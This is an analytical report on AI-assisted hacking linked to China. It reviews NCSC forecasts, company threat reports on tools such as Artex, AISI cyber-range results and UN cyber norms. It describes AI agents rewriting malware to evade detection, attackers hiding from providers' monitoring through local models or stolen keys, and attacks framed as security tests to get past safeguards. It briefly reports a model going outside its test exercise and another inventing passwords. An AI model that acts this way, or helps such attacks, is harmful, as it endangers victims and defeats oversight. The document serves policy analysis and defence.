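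The second report has better evidence about AI use. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, exploit scripts and the operators' logs. The operators had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a DeepSeek model to find ways round defences, modify exploits and produce phishing pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia.

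Hunt.io's discovery is useful support for Anthropic's claim that Chinese hackers use Claude in real attacks, because it does not rely on the word of a company that makes AI models. It is weaker evidence of Chinese state involvement. Spies would naturally target defence-related suppliers in Taiwan, but stealing website passwords through a payment platform looks more like crime. The same people could have done both, as contractors like i-Soon sometimes do.

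The Chinese operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report is even harder to connect to a government. Anthropic believes the operators, whom it calls GTG-10007, were probably in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Its AI agents took apart the software of network equipment to look for flaws, and one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military and government websites.

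Anthropic noted that this collection matched the interests of Chinese intelligence but named no sponsor. It also found that the operators directed their hands-on intrusions only at victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage unit. The case supports Mao's remark that AI-related hacking is a problem for every country, since its victims included Chinese companies. But if a group that included two undergraduates could run a programme like this, China's intelligence services could presumably run a better one. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators who once took skilled work as a hint of state backing will have to rely more on other clues.

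The September report has firmer evidence of state use by Russia than by China. Anthropic linked one operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. The NCSC's forecast also named Russia, so this evidence supports the agency's general claim but does not add to the case against China.

### Artex and the breaches in Washington

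Artex is a program that a Chinese security engineer published in July 2026 for authorised testing of computer systems. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the steps. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, says many kinds of attackers had been using it since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The developer removed the code in October, but copies were already circulating.

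On 25 November, three weeks after Mao's answer, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon among Artex's users. The report connects AI to a group that Britain and its allies had accused in August 2025 of breaking into phone companies, Salt Typhoon. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, both groups used Artex to survey networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications. Microsoft found no new techniques in the program, only familiar ones carried out very quickly. This fits the NCSC's view that AI mostly improves existing methods.

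Microsoft protects very many networks and can recognise a group from habits that have nothing to do with AI. Finding Artex in an attack does not show who carried it out. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, says that the program's requests may contain the word "artex", but warns that attackers can change such labels. (The American government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.) The FBI's November examples include thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the details of about 67,000 people, and it described the motive for those thefts as financial.

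Microsoft has also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an Artex attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* mentions only attempted sign-ins, many of which may have failed.

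On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials blamed hackers tied to China for several recent breaches of US government networks. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) says that the officials were "quite confident" about one breach, of an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. They were less sure about two others, which Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, lists as the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces, and the Agriculture Department. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

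These claims come from unnamed officials, and the New York Times could not establish how significant the breaches were. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and that Beijing generally denies such accusations.

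The table ranks the main cases by how much of the work AI did, starting with the least.

| What the AI did | Source | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, research, help with code and text | OpenAI with Microsoft, February 2024 | Two named state-linked groups |
| Reconnaissance, phishing research, study of vulnerabilities | Google, 2025 and 2026 | Groups that Google calls China-linked |
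| Reworking exploits and making phishing pages during attacks | SC Media, on Hunt.io | Chinese operators, sponsor unknown |
| Unattended search for new flaws and collection of public material | Anthropic, September 2026 | Chinese-speaking operators, no sponsor named |
| Automated scanning, password attacks and exploitation | Microsoft, November 2026 | Two named state-backed groups |
| Most steps of an intrusion, with people approving the main ones | Anthropic, November 2025 | "State-sponsored", reasons unpublished |

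The order of the last two rows is debatable, because Artex can also run an attack nearly from start to finish, but Microsoft describes more limited use of it by the two Chinese groups. More automation does not always mean more harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its September report.

Little of this evidence concerns Britain. The Bureau of AI page lists 123 Reg, a British company that registers web addresses, among the targets of campaigns linked to Artex, but does not say who attacked it. Criminals also use Artex, so the attack on 123 Reg should not count as evidence against China. The European financial firms Hunt.io mentioned and Anthropic's 30 targets, whose countries Anthropic did not name, could include British organisations. There is therefore reasonable public evidence that Chinese state-linked groups use AI, and fairly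 good evidence that some of them have targeted Britain, but no published case clearly shows such a group using AI against Britain. The NCSC may know of one from its own investigations.

### What AI companies cannot see

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If a hacker plans an attack with Claude but carries it out with DeepSeek, Anthropic sees only the planning. In the reverse case, it sees the attack but doesn't know who ordered it. If hackers download a model and run it on their own computers, no company has a record of how they use it. An intelligence service that cares about secrecy therefore has a reason to use a downloaded model, even if it is less capable than the best American ones.

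*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked groups have also run AI inside their victims' cloud accounts. The victim pays for the computing power, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Anthropic describes other cases in which attackers stole customers' access keys for Claude, so that their requests seemed to come from those customers. Anthropic caught these attackers but may well have missed others.

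A government could also steal an American frontier model and use it without the developer monitoring that use. According to AsiaOne, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had no access to its systems. Nobody has reported such a theft by China.

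Because of these gaps, the published cases are a poor sample of what Chinese hackers do with AI. They mostly involve people who used a service that was monitoring them, left their logs on an exposed server, or ran a program that was easy to detect. Artex does not conceal its activity by default, and Microsoft advises defenders to look for its sudden bursts of traffic. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, as saying that users who move very fast are "trading off on stealth". Patient groups, which Horne presumably had in mind when he called Chinese activity sophisticated and sustained, are probably underrepresented.

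Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and to punish. That is plausible for models that hackers run privately, though Artex with its default settings probably makes attacks easier to detect. The lack of a public case against a particular Chinese agency does not show that the agency avoids AI, but the NCSC cannot expect outsiders to count hidden use as evidence. The reports also do not give the fraction of Chinese operations that involve AI, which one would need to know to call its use routine.

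### When the AI is American

Most of the published cases up to the spring of 2026 involved Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's models, all of which are American. This fits poorly with Mao's claim that Britain raised hacking to hold back Chinese AI, since a campaign against Chinese AI companies would gain little from evidence that Chinese hackers preferred American models. Keeping Chinese models out of Britain would not have stopped GTG-1002, which used Claude even though Anthropic does not offer it in China.

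Beijing could fairly reply that American companies built the tools and failed to keep them from attackers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against it (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen also wrote that cyber security was entering a phase of "fully automated attack and defense". This goes further than the NCSC's description of AI as a force multiplier, and it comes from the head of the ministry that Britain links to APT31. Chen was describing a threat to China and did not say that the ministry's own officers would use such tools. Still, Mao can hardly object to the general idea that states will hack with AI, because Chen had published a stronger version of it seven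 weeks earlier.

Chinese models had become more prominent in attacks by the autumn. In its November alert, the FBI said that Artex has no model of its own and can work with Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers had examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, their low price, and a lack of visible safeguards when users present an attack as a security test. These findings cover all kinds of attackers and do not show which model Salt Typhoon used.

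Western governments can therefore object that some Chinese developers release models that will help almost anyone break into a network, whoever the hackers are. Horne did not make this complaint in the published parts of the November warning. If British ministers made it, Beijing would probably take it as confirmation of its suspicions, although the complaint would have a real security basis. The most direct remedy would be better safeguards in future models, though users who download a model can often remove them.

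## How sound the forecast for 2028 is

The NCSC had published two forecasts about AI and hacking before the one that Mao Ning called speculative, and enough time has passed to check most of their predictions.

### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered about the next two years. The agency expected AI to help attackers mainly with studying targets, writing phishing messages and sorting stolen data. It expected human experts to keep doing most of the harder work, such as writing exploits and moving between machines inside a victim's network.

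The NCSC's second forecast, from May 2025, covered the period to 2027. The NCSC expected the most significant change in that period to come from AI that finds flaws and helps to write exploits, and it warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The table summarises the main judgements and the position in early December 2026. Two entries are based on cases that Anthropic published in August 2025. In one, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In the other, someone used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200.

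| Judgement | NCSC's wording | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2024, to 2025** | | | |
| AI raises the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Serious British incidents rose in 2025, but AI's share is unknown | Cannot be scored |
| AI improves target research and social engineering | Almost certain | OpenAI and Google both reported such use | True |
| Criminals and companies sell AI hacking tools to others | Almost certain | AI-written ransomware was on sale by 2025 | True |
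| Sophisticated uses stay with expert, well-resourced attackers | Highly likely | One criminal extorted 17 organisations | Partly wrong |
| AI gives skilled states little help with lateral movement | "Minimal uplift" | Claude did much of this work for GTG-1002 | Wrong: it came early |
| **May 2025, to 2027** | | | |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner | Almost certain | The NCSC now wants fixes within hours, which is advice and not a measurement | Probably true |
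| Skilled attackers use AI to evade detection and work at scale | Highly likely | Russia's Midnight Blizzard had AI agents rewrite its malware | True, early |
| AI hacking tools reach more attackers | Highly likely | Criminals and state-linked groups used Artex | True, early |
| AI improves skilled attackers' search for zero-days | Highly likely | A group in Changsha found a dozen possible ones in a month | Probably true, early |
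| A technical surprise | Likely | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | True |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Realistic possibility | No public measure exists | Cannot be scored |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | OpenAI models managed one in a simulation, but there is no public case against a real target | Open |

The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that attackers of every kind were already using AI, so most of its correct predictions only required expecting them to continue. The two wrong predictions are more informative because the agency underestimated AI in both. It also thought that attackers would need good data of their own to train models for advanced work, but GTG-1002, the group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, used a general-purpose American model and built software around it.

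Four judgements in the table were "highly likely", by which the NCSC means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. Three of them have come true or probably have, which is roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. If the judgements are independent, the chance of all four coming true is 41 to 66 per cent (0.8⁴ to 0.9⁴). But four cases are far too few to show whether the NCSC's "highly likely" judgements come true 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and the agency chose what to forecast.

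In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. The evidence on this is mixed. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025 and then fell sharply, possibly because the NCSC changed how it counted them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that attacks had not risen to match the surge in security fixes. That counts against predictions of a large rise in AI-driven ransomware. It matters less for the forecast about China, because a spying operation that AI has improved may well be harder to notice and so may never be counted.

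### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI publishes evidence about what a model can do alone when someone orders it to attack. Its cyber range called The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. By July four publicly released models had completed them, and the best succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

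The designers of The Last Ones left a route for models to find. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, its hardest range, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows account systems, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the NCSC helped to review its design.

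Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any account. It had to obtain the password hash of the research system's chief administrator. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password.) AISI gave the models no advice on how to do this. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

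OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run, the one reported in headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

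The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100 per cent. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78 per cent success rate would be remarkable on a network where the designers knew of no way in.

AISI published a long list of limits, and they don't all matter equally for a forecast about Chinese intelligence:

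- OpenAI's safeguards were off. This matters a great deal for hackers who would have to use the model through OpenAI's own service, and not at all for hackers running a downloaded model without safeguards.
- An error in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. For a novice this would be a large gift. A state-linked group often starts with a stolen password or an unpatched machine anyway.
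- Security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. A group that wants to stay in a ministry's network for years has to avoid notice, and the test did not measure that.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. Since the goal was to obtain a credential, this may have made the task easier.
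- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI also considers the results a minimum. A bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them, and state hackers would presumably supply both. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of the acceleration slowing.

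The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a summary by the security consultancy fromIT, the NCSC now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That would include its own forecast of May 2025, which judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027.

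That judgement referred to the "development" of such attacks. OpenAI's models have developed one if a simulation counts, but the judgement still stands if the attack must have real victims, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps in the best-documented Chinese case. Even if such an attack did happen, it would not by itself prove that the NCSC had got the odds wrong, since events with a probability of 25 to 35 per cent happen fairly often. It would, however, be the third time the agency had underestimated AI.

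### The PHP flaws and the preference for known methods

In late October, researchers used AI to find critical flaws in PHP. Their discovery casts some doubt on the view the NCSC was about to publish, that AI will mostly improve and scale up existing techniques.

The discovery conflicts with the forecast less than it appears to. A new flaw becomes a known one as soon as there is a fix, so AI that discovers flaws also gives more of them to attackers who only use known ones. In this case researchers found the flaws and made sure there were fixes, whereas a hostile service would have kept the flaws secret.

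Outside tests suggest that finding unknown flaws no longer depends on rare human talent, at least for easier targets. Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models, asks them to find such flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for the model of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

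Most attackers use old flaws because finding a new one could take a skilled researcher months, and using it risks revealing it. AI is quickly reducing the time needed to find new flaws, but the risk of revealing them remains. An intelligence service might therefore use zero-days more freely but still use stolen passwords wherever they work. The NCSC's view of the mix of methods probably holds for 2027, but faster discovery could overturn it sooner than the agency's other forecasts.

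### Chinese models

All the models that solved Zero Energy are American. Chinese agencies could use American services under false pretences, as GTG-1002 did, but they also have a good supply of Chinese models. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. The British and American governments have tested four of these models for hacking ability.

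| Model and developer | Released | Result on AISI's ranges | Comparable American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | Below an American model from seven months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older, on short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) | June 2026 | Step 11 of 32 on average in The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older, on short tasks |
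| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Step 17 of 32 on average, with one complete attack in ten attempts | None named |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | Three complete attacks in ten attempts on a newer, better-defended range | Claude Mythos 5, about four and a half months older |

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), separately assessed GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Estimates depend on what the testers measure. In May, CAISI (2026) had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but that estimate covered five fields of ability, not just hacking.

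*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments, includes a test on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to write an exploit for each flaw, and the best outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. The model kept track of a long attack much better than earlier open-weight models, but it produced no verified results on unknown flaws in real systems. In the summer, then, Chinese models were fairly good at working through a weakly defended network and poor at the hardest exploit writing.

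Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the difference in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the first as a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Each model failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. AISI did not need to remove any safeguards from Kimi, which refused none of the tasks.

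Commercial tests can make Chinese models look stronger. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found DeepSeek only slightly behind a cyber model that OpenAI restricts to approved users. But AISI's ranges imitate a whole attack more closely, and similar scores on one test do not show that the models are equally useful to a hacker.

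If the lag stays at four to seven months from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. If the lag doubles, the range becomes July 2027 to January 2028. AISI expects the change during 2027, according to Faisal. The lag was measured over a year or so and may not last. But even if the model appeared on the latest of these dates, Chinese agencies would have most of 2028 to use it.

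The lag may also overstate how far behind the Chinese state is. Moonshot removed material about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training data before release. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the published model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test, while a similar version without this filtering scored 90.5. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance to make the public model less dangerous. But a stronger version evidently existed inside the company, and AISI tested the weaker one. If a Chinese ministry asked for the stronger version, Moonshot would find it hard to refuse.

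However, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, which generally means training a new model on an older one's answers. If so, American companies could slow their Chinese rivals by making such copying harder. The committee wants to restrict Chinese AI and its report reflects that aim, so the finding needs some caution. Better protection would also not affect models that people have already downloaded.

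### Computing power

American export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models and to serve hundreds of millions of customers. They constrain hacking much less, because an intelligence service only needs to run a finished model for a modest number of operations.

AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its ranges, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Ten thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $460,000. A service that wanted secrecy would need its own machines instead of buying computing at these prices, but the sum is small for a large intelligence agency. A shortage of chips could still matter if Chinese services wanted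 to search huge amounts of foreign software for new flaws, because more computing finds more flaws.

Chips also affect how quickly Chinese developers can match the next American advance. In July *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that by most assessments China either already had models as good at hacking as the new American ones or would have them in slightly less than a year. K3.1 Pro's result suggests that the shorter estimates were closer.

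### Ability, intent and use

The tests show only that models are able to do certain tasks. Breaking into a simulated office network does not show that a model can stop a real pump. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems, when it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching any industrial equipment. Later models may do better, but the Zero Energy result is stronger evidence for AI-assisted spying than for AI-assisted sabotage.

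Testing a model cannot measure anyone's intent to use it. Intent to use AI for espionage hardly needs proof, since services that already break into foreign networks have an obvious reason to do so with fewer resources. The case for intent to attack British infrastructure rests on the NCSC's unpublished intelligence, as it did before the ranges existed. The December results do not support Horne's claim about infrastructure, because they show ability but not a plan to attack.

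Routine use requires ability, willingness and enough time for a large, secretive organisation to change how it works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 98 per cent chance that Chinese agencies will have good enough models by 2028, a 97 per cent chance that they will want to use them if they have them, and a 90 per cent chance that, if both are true, AI will become a normal part of their operations in time. The combined probability is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, which is within the NCSC's range for "highly likely". Lowering the third probability to 80 per cent reduces the result to 76 per cent, just below that range.

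Nearly all the remaining doubt is about how quickly AI is being adopted and what "routinely" means. The known cases, from OpenAI's report of February 2024 to Microsoft's on Artex in November 2026, suggest that adoption was well under way with two years to go. If "routinely" is read moderately, to mean that AI is a normal tool at several stages of an attack, a probability above 90 per cent would be easy to defend.

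### Too cautious or too alarming

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC published its forecast on 3 November, before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The forecast's description of AI as a force multiplier for human hackers may already understate what AI can do. By 2028 a state could plausibly hand whole operations to AI, with an officer choosing the target and reading the results.

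Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has given a reason to expect attackers to benefit first. In the post that Martin reported in September, Chismon starts from a maxim by Halvar Flake, a security researcher, that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political. An exploit either works or fails, so an AI agent gets immediate feedback on whether to try something else. Defensive work rarely gives such a clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a badly chosen firewall rule can shut down a business just as an intruder can. Someone therefore has to approve each defensive action, and Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

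This argument is good for criminals, who lose little when an attack fails, but weaker for spies. A Chinese officer whose AI agent sets off an alarm in a British ministry may lose access that took years to obtain and cause a diplomatic quarrel. A signal that the exploit worked does not measure that risk, which is partly political, so the officer may want to approve the agent's steps one at a time. That would slow full automation but would not stop routine use.

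Sceptics have mostly disputed particular claims about AI hacking rather than the forecast for 2028. Dan Tentler's doubt that attackers could get such good work out of AI models was reasonable in November 2025 but is hard to defend now, given AISI's range results. Kevin Beaumont's complaint about missing technical traces still applies to much of what companies and governments publish. The attacks that come to light also often use simple methods. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

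The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, gives a more general reason for doubt. Maschmeyer's 2021 article "The Subversive Trilemma" argued that hackers have to trade off speed, the intensity of the damage and control over its effects. A quick operation tends to do little damage or to have effects the hackers can't control, and a damaging, well-controlled one takes a long time to prepare. AI helps with speed and might ease the whole trade-off by making preparation faster, but an agent that invents passwords, as Claude did for GTG-1002, or goes outside its exercise, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, makes control harder.

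Maschmeyer's argument that cyber operations tend to gain speed, intensity or control only by losing some of the others is a serious objection to predictions that AI will soon let China switch off parts of Britain at will. A government planning to stop a port's cranes on a chosen day needs all three at once. The trilemma barely applies to spying, because copying a ministry's emails does no visible damage and can be done slowly. Spying alone would be enough to make the NCSC's forecast of routine use come true.

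## UN rules or allied action on AI and hacking

The only proposal in Mao Ning's answer of 4 November was that countries should write new rules at the United Nations on the cyber security risks of AI. Britain has mostly preferred to apply existing rules and to act with its allies when it thinks another state has broken them. The two governments are closer on this than on the rest of the dispute. Both accepted the same UN norms in 2015, and both say that states should not attack each other's power stations. They disagree about whether to add to those norms and who may declare that a state has broken them.

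### What China has proposed

The closest thing to a source for Mao's remark is *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which China submitted to a UN meeting in New York in July 2026. Its key sentence is "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". Its examples of such infrastructure include energy, transport, water, finance and the defence industry. China also asks for international rules that keep up with AI and a global system to test large models and grade their risks.

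A ban on sabotage would cover an AI-run attack that blacked out a city, because the wording does not depend on the tool used. It would not cover most of what the NCSC expects. Copying a ministry's emails is not sabotage, and neither is breaking into a waterworks' computer systems and waiting for a crisis. China's Global Initiative on Data Security of 2020 went further and asked states to oppose the theft of important data from other countries' critical infrastructure. If Britain and its allies are right about Salt Typhoon, the break-ins at phone companies clearly breached that standard.

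Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, made a fuller argument about AI in a speech in Geneva in May (Wang 2026, *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*). Wang warned that AI leaves governments less time to respond to an attack, and that two states could misread each other and drift into a conflict because hackers are hard to identify. Wang also objected that an American company had let only a small circle of organisations test a powerful new model. Wang must have meant Anthropic and its model Mythos. Wang ended by offering to "jointly formulate international rules on AI and cybersecurity", but did not suggest which uses of AI such rules should forbid.

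China added AI to its list late. In a UN debate in autumn 2025, Shen asked for new rules on data security, supply chains and attribution (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). China was still proposing data and supply chains as topics in March 2026, according to *From launch to delivery*, an analysis by the European think tank interface. The American model Mythos appeared in April, and Wang called for AI rules in early May, six months before the British warning. The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the call.

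China's general AI policies do not fill the gap in rules on AI and hacking. Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, but sets no limits on hacking by states. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes safety, reliability and controllability among its aims, and Mao ended with almost the same words on 4 November.

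Chinese officials were promoting cooperation on AI during the quarrel with London, at China's annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen from 2 to 5 November. Premier Li Qiang told the conference on 3 November that China would respect other countries' legitimate cyber security concerns and oppose a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). Mao made the same promise to reporters that day, but a day later she treated Britain's concern as a pretext. The word "legitimate" evidently lets Beijing decide which concerns count.

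The conference's main outcome was an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) lists its four headings as openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit. None of these is about hacking by states. Xinhua also mentions a report on frontier AI risks and a remark by the engineer Wang Jian that open-source developers everywhere must balance sharing with controlling risk. That balance is especially awkward for China, which wants rules for dangerous AI while its companies publish capable models for anyone to download.

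In its July position paper, China combined rules on hacking with rules on trade. It wants every country to be free to choose its AI products, and it warns against "over-securitization", meaning treating ordinary business as a security threat. Mao combined the same two subjects in her answer about Britain. A British minister could easily accept the sentence about sabotage but would hesitate over a text that Beijing could later quote against a decision like the one on Huawei.

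### What the UN already has

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of Britain, China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Under other norms, they should not let hackers use their territory for wrongful acts, and should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone.

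The experts also wrote that accusations that states committed wrongful acts should be substantiated. Britain accepted this principle, so Mao could have quoted it against Britain. The principle applies well to the Electoral Commission case but less well to a forecast.

In July 2025, a UN working group finished four years of talks on how to advance the norms. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts its agreement on a permanent body as a major outcome. The group said less about AI. According to IISD's summary, its final report noted the need to protect AI systems and their training data, which is a different problem from governments using AI to break into networks.

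The permanent body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026 and set the first meetings of its two expert groups for 7 to 11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the body works by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. Governments have already vetoed 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason.

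The UN's other work on AI does not clearly cover AI-assisted hacking by states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, but it limited both to non-military matters. Governments discuss military AI separately. In those talks China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Intelligence services do much of the hacking that Britain complains about, and their work could fall under either set of talks or neither.

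The Global Mechanism is probably the best place for the rules Mao wants. Its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the AI dialogue, so the two could at least share what they learn. But in July New Zealand, one of Britain's Five Eyes partners, asked the Mechanism to leave AI governance to other UN bodies and focus on understanding how AI affects cyber security.

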